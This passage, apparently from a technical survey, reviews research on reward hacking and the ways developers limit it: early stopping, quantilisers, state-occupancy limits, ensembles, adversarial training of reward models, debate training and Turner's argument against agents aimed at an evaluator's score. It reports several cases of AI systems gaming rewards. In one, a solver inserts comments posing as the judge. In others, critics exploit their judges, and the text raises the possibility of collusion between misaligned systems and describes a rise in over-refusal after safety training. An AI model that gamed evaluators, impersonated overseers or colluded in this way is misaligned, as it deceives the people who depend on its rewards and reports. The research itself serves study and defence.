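Developers can also stop training while true quality is still rising. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often this would matter by optimising agents in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made each proxy reward by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimisation got stronger. In the rest, stopping early would have lowered the true reward or made no difference.

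They explain the fall geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a shape with flat faces. Each reward rises steadily in its own fixed direction through this shape. Inside the shape, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90° apart. At a face, the policy has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

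If the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, no move within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. If θ is 60°, training should stop once the policy can only improve the proxy by moving more than 30° away from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping method from this geometry and prove that it keeps the true reward from falling. But choosing θ requires knowing something about the true reward. If the estimate is too high, training stops too soon, and if it is too low, the guarantee fails.

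For a language model, developers would more likely look for the peak by measuring quality at intervals, which requires an answer key, a gold evaluator or people. To distinguish a win rate of 60% from one of 57% with 95% confidence, they would need about 2,100 independent judgements at each checkpoint. This isn't possible on tasks that people can't judge reliably, and a gold evaluator that shares the proxy's errors makes the peak appear later than it is. Stopping also applies to every prompt at once, so developers give up further gains on some prompts to avoid losses on others.

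### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, proposed limiting selection itself. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of curing cancer, where an imperfect goal might reward reducing cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A maximiser would choose that plan if it scored highest. If the base distribution consists of plans that people would propose, this one is so rare that a quantiliser would be unlikely to pick it.

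The guarantee holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base policy. If costs are never negative, the expected cost can't rise by more than the same factor, which is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. If the base policy's mistakes cost a firm an average of £2 per contract, a 1% quantiliser's mistakes can't cost more than £200 per contract on average, however wrong its evaluator is.

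Quantilisation limits rare exploits much more tightly than a cap on KL divergence does. A 1% quantiliser samples at random from the top-scoring 1% of the base policy's outputs, so it makes any output at most 100 times more likely. If exploits make up one in a million of the base policy's outputs, they make up at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could return exploits about 38% of the time.

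Quantilising also limits improvement. If scores are normally distributed, a 1% quantiliser's outputs average 2.67 standard deviations above the base policy's, and a 10% quantiliser's average 1.75. The tilted policy could reach 3.03 and 2.15 at the same KL divergences from the base policy. Best-of-100, like the 1% quantiliser, makes no output more than 100 times as probable as it is under the base policy, but its average gain is only 2.51. The quantiliser achieves the highest average score possible under that limit, and Taylor proved that it is optimal among strategies with the same kind of cost guarantee.

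*When to use quantilization* states that that result assumes whatever the utility function leaves out can only make an action worse. That assumption may suit a narrow task with hidden side effects, but it is less suitable when an unusual action could also bring large benefits that the utility function doesn't count.

A guarantee relative to the base distribution also depends on how safe that distribution is. If one in 10,000 of its actions would be disastrous, a 1% quantiliser might choose a disastrous action 1% of the time. MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires two rare actions in a row, and the agent quantilises each separately with q = 0.01, the disaster can become 10,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy isn't fundamentally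 harder than ordinary optimisation.

### Limiting the states a policy reaches

KL penalties have a similar problem when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, because they usually compare the actions two policies would take in the same state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated diabetes patient, with a proxy reward that favours saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has almost the same distribution of actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

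They instead limit the change in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Their guarantee starts from r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

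true gain ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the new policy's states and actions, where μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the base policy's. It has the same form as the penalty in conservative Q-learning, but includes states as well as actions.

With r = 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward must gain at least 0.19 of true reward if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers can estimate r by grading ordinary outputs, and the bound holds even if those outputs include no exploits. A limit of χ² = 2 keeps an exploit with a base rate of one in a million below about 0.14% of outputs. Every policy within that limit has a KL divergence of at most 1.1 nats, but a KL limit of 1.1 nats alone would allow the same exploit to reach about 10% of outputs.

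Laidlaw and colleagues tested these limits in five settings. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the unrestricted policy used self-driving cars to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. For the chat assistant, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
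|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting which states the policy visits helped most with glucose, where the KL limit on actions gave no improvement. The loss in performance varied widely. For glucose, the policy with the χ² limit achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, but for the pandemic it achieved only 11%.

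For the chat assistant, limiting states is equivalent to limiting actions, because the episode ends after a single answer. The two limits would differ for an assistant that holds long conversations or uses tools. In the single-answer experiment, the advantage of χ² over KL divergence was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the assistant on the "true" reward model, because they had found that a policy could exploit it too.

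These results are also somewhat optimistic, because each entry for a limited policy uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation r but treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy and train the policy to maximise its result under the worst of them. In the same units as before, that worst result is a true gain of

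r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For r = 0.8 and g = 1, it compares with the earlier guarantee as follows.

| χ² | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case over all such rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new formula gives a clearly better guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy, but makes little difference for those that move further away. In most of the same test settings, the resulting policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. On the true reward, Liu and colleagues describe them only as competitive. This is expected, because preparing a policy for other possible rewards gives up some of the possible improvement on the true one.

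A second version narrows the set of rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. The policy then doesn't have to guard against absurd rewards, and the method shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. The advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, and Liu and colleagues couldn't choose suitable features for the glucose task without medical expertise.

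The guarantee also depends heavily on r. A policy with g = 1 and χ² = 2 is certain to gain at least 0.20 if r is 0.8, but could lose up to 0.65 if r is 0.3. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r, and used values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different settings.

Both methods also use another learned network to estimate how often the new policy visits each state compared with the base policy. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still visited states that the base policy never reached, and that more training reduced these visits. The correlation provides no information about the reward in those states, so in theory the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. A policy that follows the method strictly has to avoid all such states, even if one contains a much better solution than any the base policy has found.

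## Strengthening the evaluator

Developers limit how far training can move a policy from the base policy because they can't trust the evaluator far from it, but these limits also rule out possible improvements. The alternative is to make the evaluator accurate on more of the outputs that training can reach. It can still make errors, as long as they are too small or too hard to find for the policy to exploit before training ends.

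### Relabelling the policy's outputs

The most direct method is to pause training, sample the current policy's outputs, ask people to grade or compare them, and retrain the evaluator with the new labels included. Training then resumes against the new evaluator, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Leike and colleagues normally did this in their 2017 experiments, and the endless Pong rallies came from runs without it. The new labels correct a reward model's estimates for the outputs that the policy now favours, just as real outcomes correct the estimates of an online agent's value critic.

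This method relies on the policy's own training to expose exploits. An exploit that is too rare to find among the base policy's outputs becomes easier to find as training makes it more common. Once it appears in 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing it. Relabelling therefore tends to catch an exploit only after the policy has started to use it.

A dominant exploit can also hide the next one. Suppose training reaches the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.2, there are three kinds of exploit, and all other outputs have the same score. Each round of relabelling removes only the most common kind. The last three columns show each kind's share of the policy's outputs.

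| Exploit | Base rate | Lead in score | Before relabelling | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 6 | 99.9% | removed | removed |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 0.07% | 99.9% | removed |
| C | 1 in 100 million | 4 | under 0.001% | 0.07% | 83% |

While A dominates, a sample of 300 outputs has only an 18% chance of including B. Two rounds of relabelling remove two exploits completely, but 83% of the outputs are still exploits. Relabelling may work better in practice, because labelling one exploit often lowers the scores of similar ones and training seldom reaches the exact optimum. It may also work worse, because retraining can introduce new errors.

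More labels don't help when an exploit fools the people who supply them, as when the robot hand only seemed to grasp the ball.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several evaluators, often reward models trained on different samples of the data or with different random seeds. The policy's reward can be their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the evaluators disagree.

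Suppose an ensemble has five members, each of which either scores an exploit correctly or overrates it by 5 points. The table shows how much the combined score overrates the exploit.

| Members that overrate the exploit | Average | Lowest score | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ensemble works well against an error that only one member makes, but no way of combining the scores corrects an error that all its members share. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. That work includes *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023).

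Bukharin and colleagues also tested how well disagreement between reward models predicts answer quality. They trained two reward models with different random seeds and compared their disagreement about each answer with a gold evaluator's score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers from the base policy and −0.70 for answers from a model they had trained to find a reward model's errors. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but penalising every small disagreement mostly adds noise to the reward.

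Ensemble members trained on similar data are likely to share errors, such as favouring citations even when they are invented. Judges from different families also shared some errors in Zhou's experiments. A separate exploit detector added to the reward has the same weakness, because its output becomes another learned score for the policy to optimise.

### Training an adversary to find errors

Bukharin and colleagues look for a reward model's errors before the policy can exploit them. They use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a language model that writes answers which the target reward model overrates. To recognise such answers without asking people, they use a second reward model. After rescaling both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they give the adversary a reward of

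R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold

R₁ − C otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score for an answer and R₂ is the second model's. The threshold is the target's average score for the base policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −3 receives a reward of 31, while one that both models score at 2 receives −18. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that the second model scores very low but the target scores above average.

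Bukharin and colleagues count an answer as an error if it passes the threshold and its R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the base policy's answers. They pair each error with an answer from the base policy that the target scored above average, and label the base policy's answer as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

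They also attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversary's answer above an alternative that human judges preferred. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy against the same reward model for three times as long as was best for quality.

| Target reward model | Success rate of the adversary | Success rate of the over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
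| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The judges assessed only about 50 answers for each method, but the differences are large. Many of the exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 rewarded text without punctuation.

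These attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, but this is limited evidence for ensembles because the method looks specifically for errors that the second model doesn't share. Llama-Nemotron was the second model in the attack on Nemotron-4, so that attack could hardly have produced answers that it also overrated. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that both models overrate.

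Adding the found errors to the reward models' training data let policies keep improving on the base policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the experiments with a gold evaluator, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay the decline. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

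The attack failed after two rounds, which is better evidence of robustness than a test on old exploits because each round trained a new adversary against the new reward model. But every adversary had the same kind of reward and started from the same language model. In the Go experiments, adversarially trained defenders resisted the attacks they had been trained against but still lost to newly trained adversaries.

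### Repairing known weaknesses

*ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) applies adversarial search to safety training, where an evaluator's error can lead the policy to give harmful answers. Another language model writes requests by combining a topic, persona, goal and tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks for a realistic deepfake to show to a jury. The same model writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each request. The search then tests whether the reward model gives the harmful answer a high score, and whether an LLM judge finds the policy's own response harmful. Later requests are more likely to reuse elements of successful ones.

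Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the failures it missed, because the old one would go on rewarding some of the harmful answers. They then train the policy against the repaired reward model. With about 4,000 examples from the search, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy responded safely to 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, up from 75%. The same two-step training on 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset reached 88%.

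After the repair, a second search exposed failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%, which shows that the repair covered most of what the search could find. The second search drew on the same topics and tactics as the first, so it doesn't show how the system would respond to other kinds of attack. The harmful answers used to test the reward model also came from a model told to write them, whereas training would select a policy for whatever the reward model scored highest. The 4.3% therefore doesn't measure how long the reward model would withstand further optimisation.

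The repair also raised the policy's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous from 7% to 10%. Without training examples that discouraged such refusals, the rate was 19%. Liang and colleagues think that trying to remove the last few failures would make the policy too cautious.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair a reward model without training it again. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is w · h, where w is the list of weights. The method takes pairs in which the model preferred an exploit to a good answer, subtracts the good answer's numbers from the exploit's, and averages the differences. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that the model mistakes for quality. For a single direction, the edit is

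new w = w − α(w · v)v

where α sets the strength. For several kinds of exploit, the method removes all their directions together.

Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1). A good answer with h = (2, 0.5) scores 8, and an exploit with h = (1, 2) scores 11. With α = 1, the new weights are (3, 0), so the good answer scores 6 and the exploit scores 3.

Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, many of them about law and compliance. In each legal pair, one answer was an exploit that closely matched the good answer in length and style but contained a fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Before the edit, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of all test pairs. When the exploit left out necessary caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. The edit raised accuracy on the weaknesses it targeted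 by more than 20 percentage points on average, leaving it more than 13 points higher than fine-tuning on similar examples did. On the other weaknesses, accuracy rose for five models and fell for three.

For all eight models, the chosen α was greater than 1, so the edited models penalised the pattern they had previously rewarded. In the example above, α = 1.25 gives weights of (3, −1). A policy might then gain by avoiding that pattern even where a good answer needs it. Liu and colleagues showed that the edit removes known errors, but they did not train any policy against the edited models. A policy could still find exploits that depend on the remaining weights.

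### Training a critic to argue against the policy

Debate helps the evaluator judge each answer, whereas the methods described so far try to correct the evaluator before or between periods of training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue in front of a judge, so that each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The judge may then recognise an error that it wouldn't have found alone.

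*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult competition-style maths problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which here was the verdicts of an LLM judge. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

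The same policy network wrote a solution as the solver and then a critique of it as the critic. The judge read both and gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the network in both roles. An answer key measured accuracy, but it supplied the reward only in a separate comparison run.

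| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | fell |
| Judge with a trained critic | 0.747 | stayed close to the peak |
| Answer key | 0.773 | levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and there was only one run with the answer key.

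They consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't easily tell when to stop.

To track exploitation, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects FN correct answers and TN wrong ones. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

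Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the pass rate rises from 75% to 96%, but the MCC falls to 0.20. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

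With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a trained critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't learn the same impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

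Slower training may explain part of this stability. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so the solver had been under less optimisation pressure after the same number of steps. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. Accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and critic suggested that both had largely stopped improving by then.

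Several simpler changes did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up exploitation, because it often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps lowered the peak and worsened the later decline. In early experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

### When the judge needs the critic

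A critic can help only if it has information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on five model-task pairings, covering programming and abstract puzzles, without training the critic or the judge. Debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

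Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge to test how its ability affects training. They switched off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the policy's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. In early experiments with the normal judge, they found no benefit from the extra reply.

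The arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations in capital letters, and the solver's replies also became aggressive. Accuracy still improved, so the reward could favour correct solutions even when much of the debate was misleading.

### When critics exploit the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy remained stable at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

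Instructions did not prevent this behaviour. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge, unless developers restrict what the players can do.

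They contrast their results with a concurrent study in which critics also learned to exploit a weaker judge. In that study, the critics' harsh but unfounded objections led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions. In a version with several turns, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solutions still became more accurate.

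Accuracy can rise in these conditions because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. If critics persuade the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, the judge is a very poor classifier, but a correct solution still receives ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training therefore still favours correct solutions, until critics get correct and wrong solutions rejected at the same rate.

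Kenton and colleagues note that the concurrent study used easier maths problems, most of which its policy, Qwen3-30B, could solve before training. They think the other researchers limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens so that it still had something to learn. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's weights. Their policy had room to improve both at solving problems and at finding mistakes. These differences may explain why their judge remained more reliable, but no experiment varied them one at a time. Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit suggest that restrictions on the critic are at least as important.

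A word limit can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less concerned about false claims by the critic, because developers discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer. The false claims matter if they make the reward a worse guide to which solutions are correct.

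The method also assumes that the solver and critic both try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge. All these debate-training results come from maths, where each problem has one correct answer, and Zhou's method of making the judge answer first also depends on this. It is unknown whether a critic would help as much with an explanation of a contract, where a persuasive but mistaken objection may be harder to refute because nobody can check a final number.

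### Keeping pace with the policy

A repaired evaluator becomes outdated as the policy learns to produce new kinds of output. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by updating the criteria at every training step. A rubric writer and the policy share a base network, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. The rubric writer gets a higher reward for criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers, cover different aspects of quality, agree with rubrics prepared in advance, and help the policy revise its answers.

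Ding and colleagues report better results on medical and general tests than with fixed rubrics. But DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that applies the criteria, didn't change during training and also judged the final evaluation. New criteria can't correct a judge that wrongly decides an answer meets them, and using the same judge for the final evaluation could hide such errors. Rewarding the writer for separating answers also doesn't guarantee that its criteria rank them correctly, so the agreement with prepared rubrics matters.

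The methods place very different demands on developers.

| Method | Labels or examples needed | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | New human judgements in each round | Retraining the evaluator in each round |
| Ensemble | None beyond the original data | Training and running every member |
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | None beyond the original data | 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF |
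| *ARES* | No new human labels for training | About 13 hours on eight GPUs |
| *HARVE* | About 240 matched pairs, prepared with help from lawyers and law students | Very little |
| Debate | No answer key | More training steps, and a critique for the judge to read with each solution |
| *EvoRubrics* | Prepared rubrics, though one variant needs none | Scoring every answer against several rubrics at each step |

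In the method of Bukharin and colleagues, each round takes 192 GPU-hours to train the adversary and 32 to retrain the reward model, so finding errors takes six times as much computation as learning from them. The Go experiments had a similar imbalance. The adversary also has to search at least as well as the policy will, so the computation needed is likely to grow with the policy. The GPU-hour figures come from experiments with a policy and reward models of 8 billion parameters, and those experiments don't show that two rounds would be enough for a much more capable policy.

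Debate may keep pace with the policy more easily because the critic is the same network and improves along with it, but the judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic to say directly whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learned only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. A critic may therefore recognise an error and still fail to persuade the judge.

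Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent it is. Developers could replace or retrain the judge as the policy improves, but they would need evidence that the new judge was more accurate on the current policy's answers. That evidence is hard to get for tasks without an answer key.

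## Whether an agent should be aimed at an evaluator's score

Limiting the policy and improving the evaluator both keep a high score as the agent's goal. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, at first with Garrett Baker, argued that this goal is the mistake. He thinks that a capable agent trying to score highly will exploit any evaluator people can build, and that developers should therefore stop designing such agents.

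Turner's argument concerns designs that combine an agent that proposes plans with an evaluator that rates them. Developers who want diamonds, for example, would build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then an agent that aims only to find highly rated plans. The evaluator is part of how the finished agent makes decisions, whether or not it also supplied rewards in training. It doesn't have to exist physically. An agent could aim for the plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highest after long thought, and the argument would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the agent tampering with the evaluator.

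### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent looks for the plan that its evaluator rates highest.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.
3. Any evaluator that people can build greatly overrates some of those plans.
4. A strong enough search finds the overrated plans.

If these conditions all hold, the agent ends up carrying out an exploit, even without a malfunction. The agent is pursuing high ratings, as its designers intended, and the evaluator may rate ordinary plans accurately.

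An agent with ten possible actions at each step has ten billion possible plans of ten steps and 10¹⁰⁰ of a hundred steps. Good plans multiply as well as exploits, so this growth alone doesn't show that exploits will outnumber them. Turner also argues that the kind of top-rated plan that takes the fewest steps will be the most numerous. Suppose an exploit takes 20 particular steps, a good plan takes 30, and both get the highest rating. Ten billion times as many long plans begin with the exploit as with the good plan, because the exploit leaves ten more steps free. An agent that picked at random among the top-rated plans would almost always pick an exploit. In Turner's own example, an agent builds a second AI to persuade the evaluator because this takes fewer steps than doing the persuading itself.

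That calculation treats all sequences of actions as equally likely, which they would not be for an agent that starts from the kinds of plan people propose, as a quantiliser might.

The claim that every evaluator greatly overrates something rests mostly on examples. In one, the evaluator is a group of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. Turner expects that some of the many possible plans would impair their judgement and lead them to give an enormous score. In another, the evaluator is a program that predicts the number of diamonds in a hundred years' time, and some plans would exploit errors in its prediction or its definition of a diamond. He sees no sign that a secure evaluator would be easier to build for simpler goals, such as planting flowers. He is about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar ability, and about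 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. These are personal estimates, and no experiment has tested the kind of agent he has in mind.

An evaluator that gives a score of 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to all others can't be exploited, so Turner's claim has at least one exception. He accepted this and limited the claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. This weakens his argument only slightly, because such plans are the main reason to build a capable planner.

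Whether a search finds an exploit depends on how rare exploits are, how the search works and whether good plans score just as highly. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that comes close to considering every plan. He agrees that the danger is a matter of degree. Someone choosing between three research projects might undervalue one because they are in a bad mood, but the mistake is unlikely to do them serious harm.

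Turner also doubts that developers can keep an evaluator ahead of the agent by improving both together. The usual hope, which Leike and colleagues shared, is that judging a plan is easier than devising one, but Turner argues that this need not be true when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to mislead it. The debate experiments are mildly encouraging because a trained critic helped a weaker judge, but they used maths problems with definite answers and a policy far weaker than the agents that worry Turner.

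### Pursuing a score and using one

Turner doesn't object to agents that evaluate plans. If he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he uses an evaluation, but his goal is to have fun. If his only goal were instead to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun, he would have a reason to look for plans that sounded wonderful because of some flaw in his judgement, and he wouldn't care if the day turned out to be dull.

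An agent that wants fun and an agent that wants a high rating choose differently once they learn that a rating is wrong. Suppose plan A is rated 8 and plan B is rated 20, and both agents discover that 18 of B's points are error. The agent that wants fun lowers its estimate of B to 2 and chooses A, while the agent that wants a high rating still chooses B and may look for more plans like it. If neither agent notices the error, both choose B, so wanting fun protects an agent only from errors it can detect or anticipate.

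Turner uses the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard to illustrate how the difference might grow. In one version of the story the boy cares about working hard, and in the other he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. Both boys behave well at first, but the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously overrates any plan that involves spending time near the teacher. The boy who cares about her ratings learns this and does a little less work. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds larger errors in her ratings, until his behaviour has nothing to do with school. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for these errors.

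The hard-working boy can still make mistakes. In one case Turner discussed, the boy reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less easily distracted. He chooses the operation because he overrates it, and it would kill him. Turner accepts that this could happen. He claims only that the boy isn't searching for plans that he would overrate, and that an intelligent agent that knows it can be misled will try to avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it.

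Wei Dai, responding to Turner's argument, questioned how much protection this gives. People mostly care about things in the world and consider few plans, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent harmful ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win support, but he said the objection had raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are.

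Wei Dai also worried that an agent that searches less thoroughly would lose to one that searches for the highest-rated plan. Turner thinks the opposite is more likely, because an exhaustive search wastes effort, first on finding plans that fool the evaluator and then on protecting the evaluator from them. This argument is plausible for a search over all plans, but it doesn't show how much search would be best.

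### Whether trained-in values avoid the problem

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disputed the premise about evaluators. He thought Turner's objection applied to simple evaluators that never change, consider only a plan's consequences and have to rate an enormous range of plans. A more complex evaluator might compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average, so losing a few patterns would make little difference. It could also lower the rating of a plan that seemed suspicious, even if the plan's predicted consequences looked good.

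Averaging protects against a few isolated errors, but less well against a search that combines many small ones, as the attacks on nearly linear image classifiers did. Updating the evaluator is probably more useful, though in the experiments on relabelling and adversarial training, the corrections dealt mainly with errors that a search had already found.

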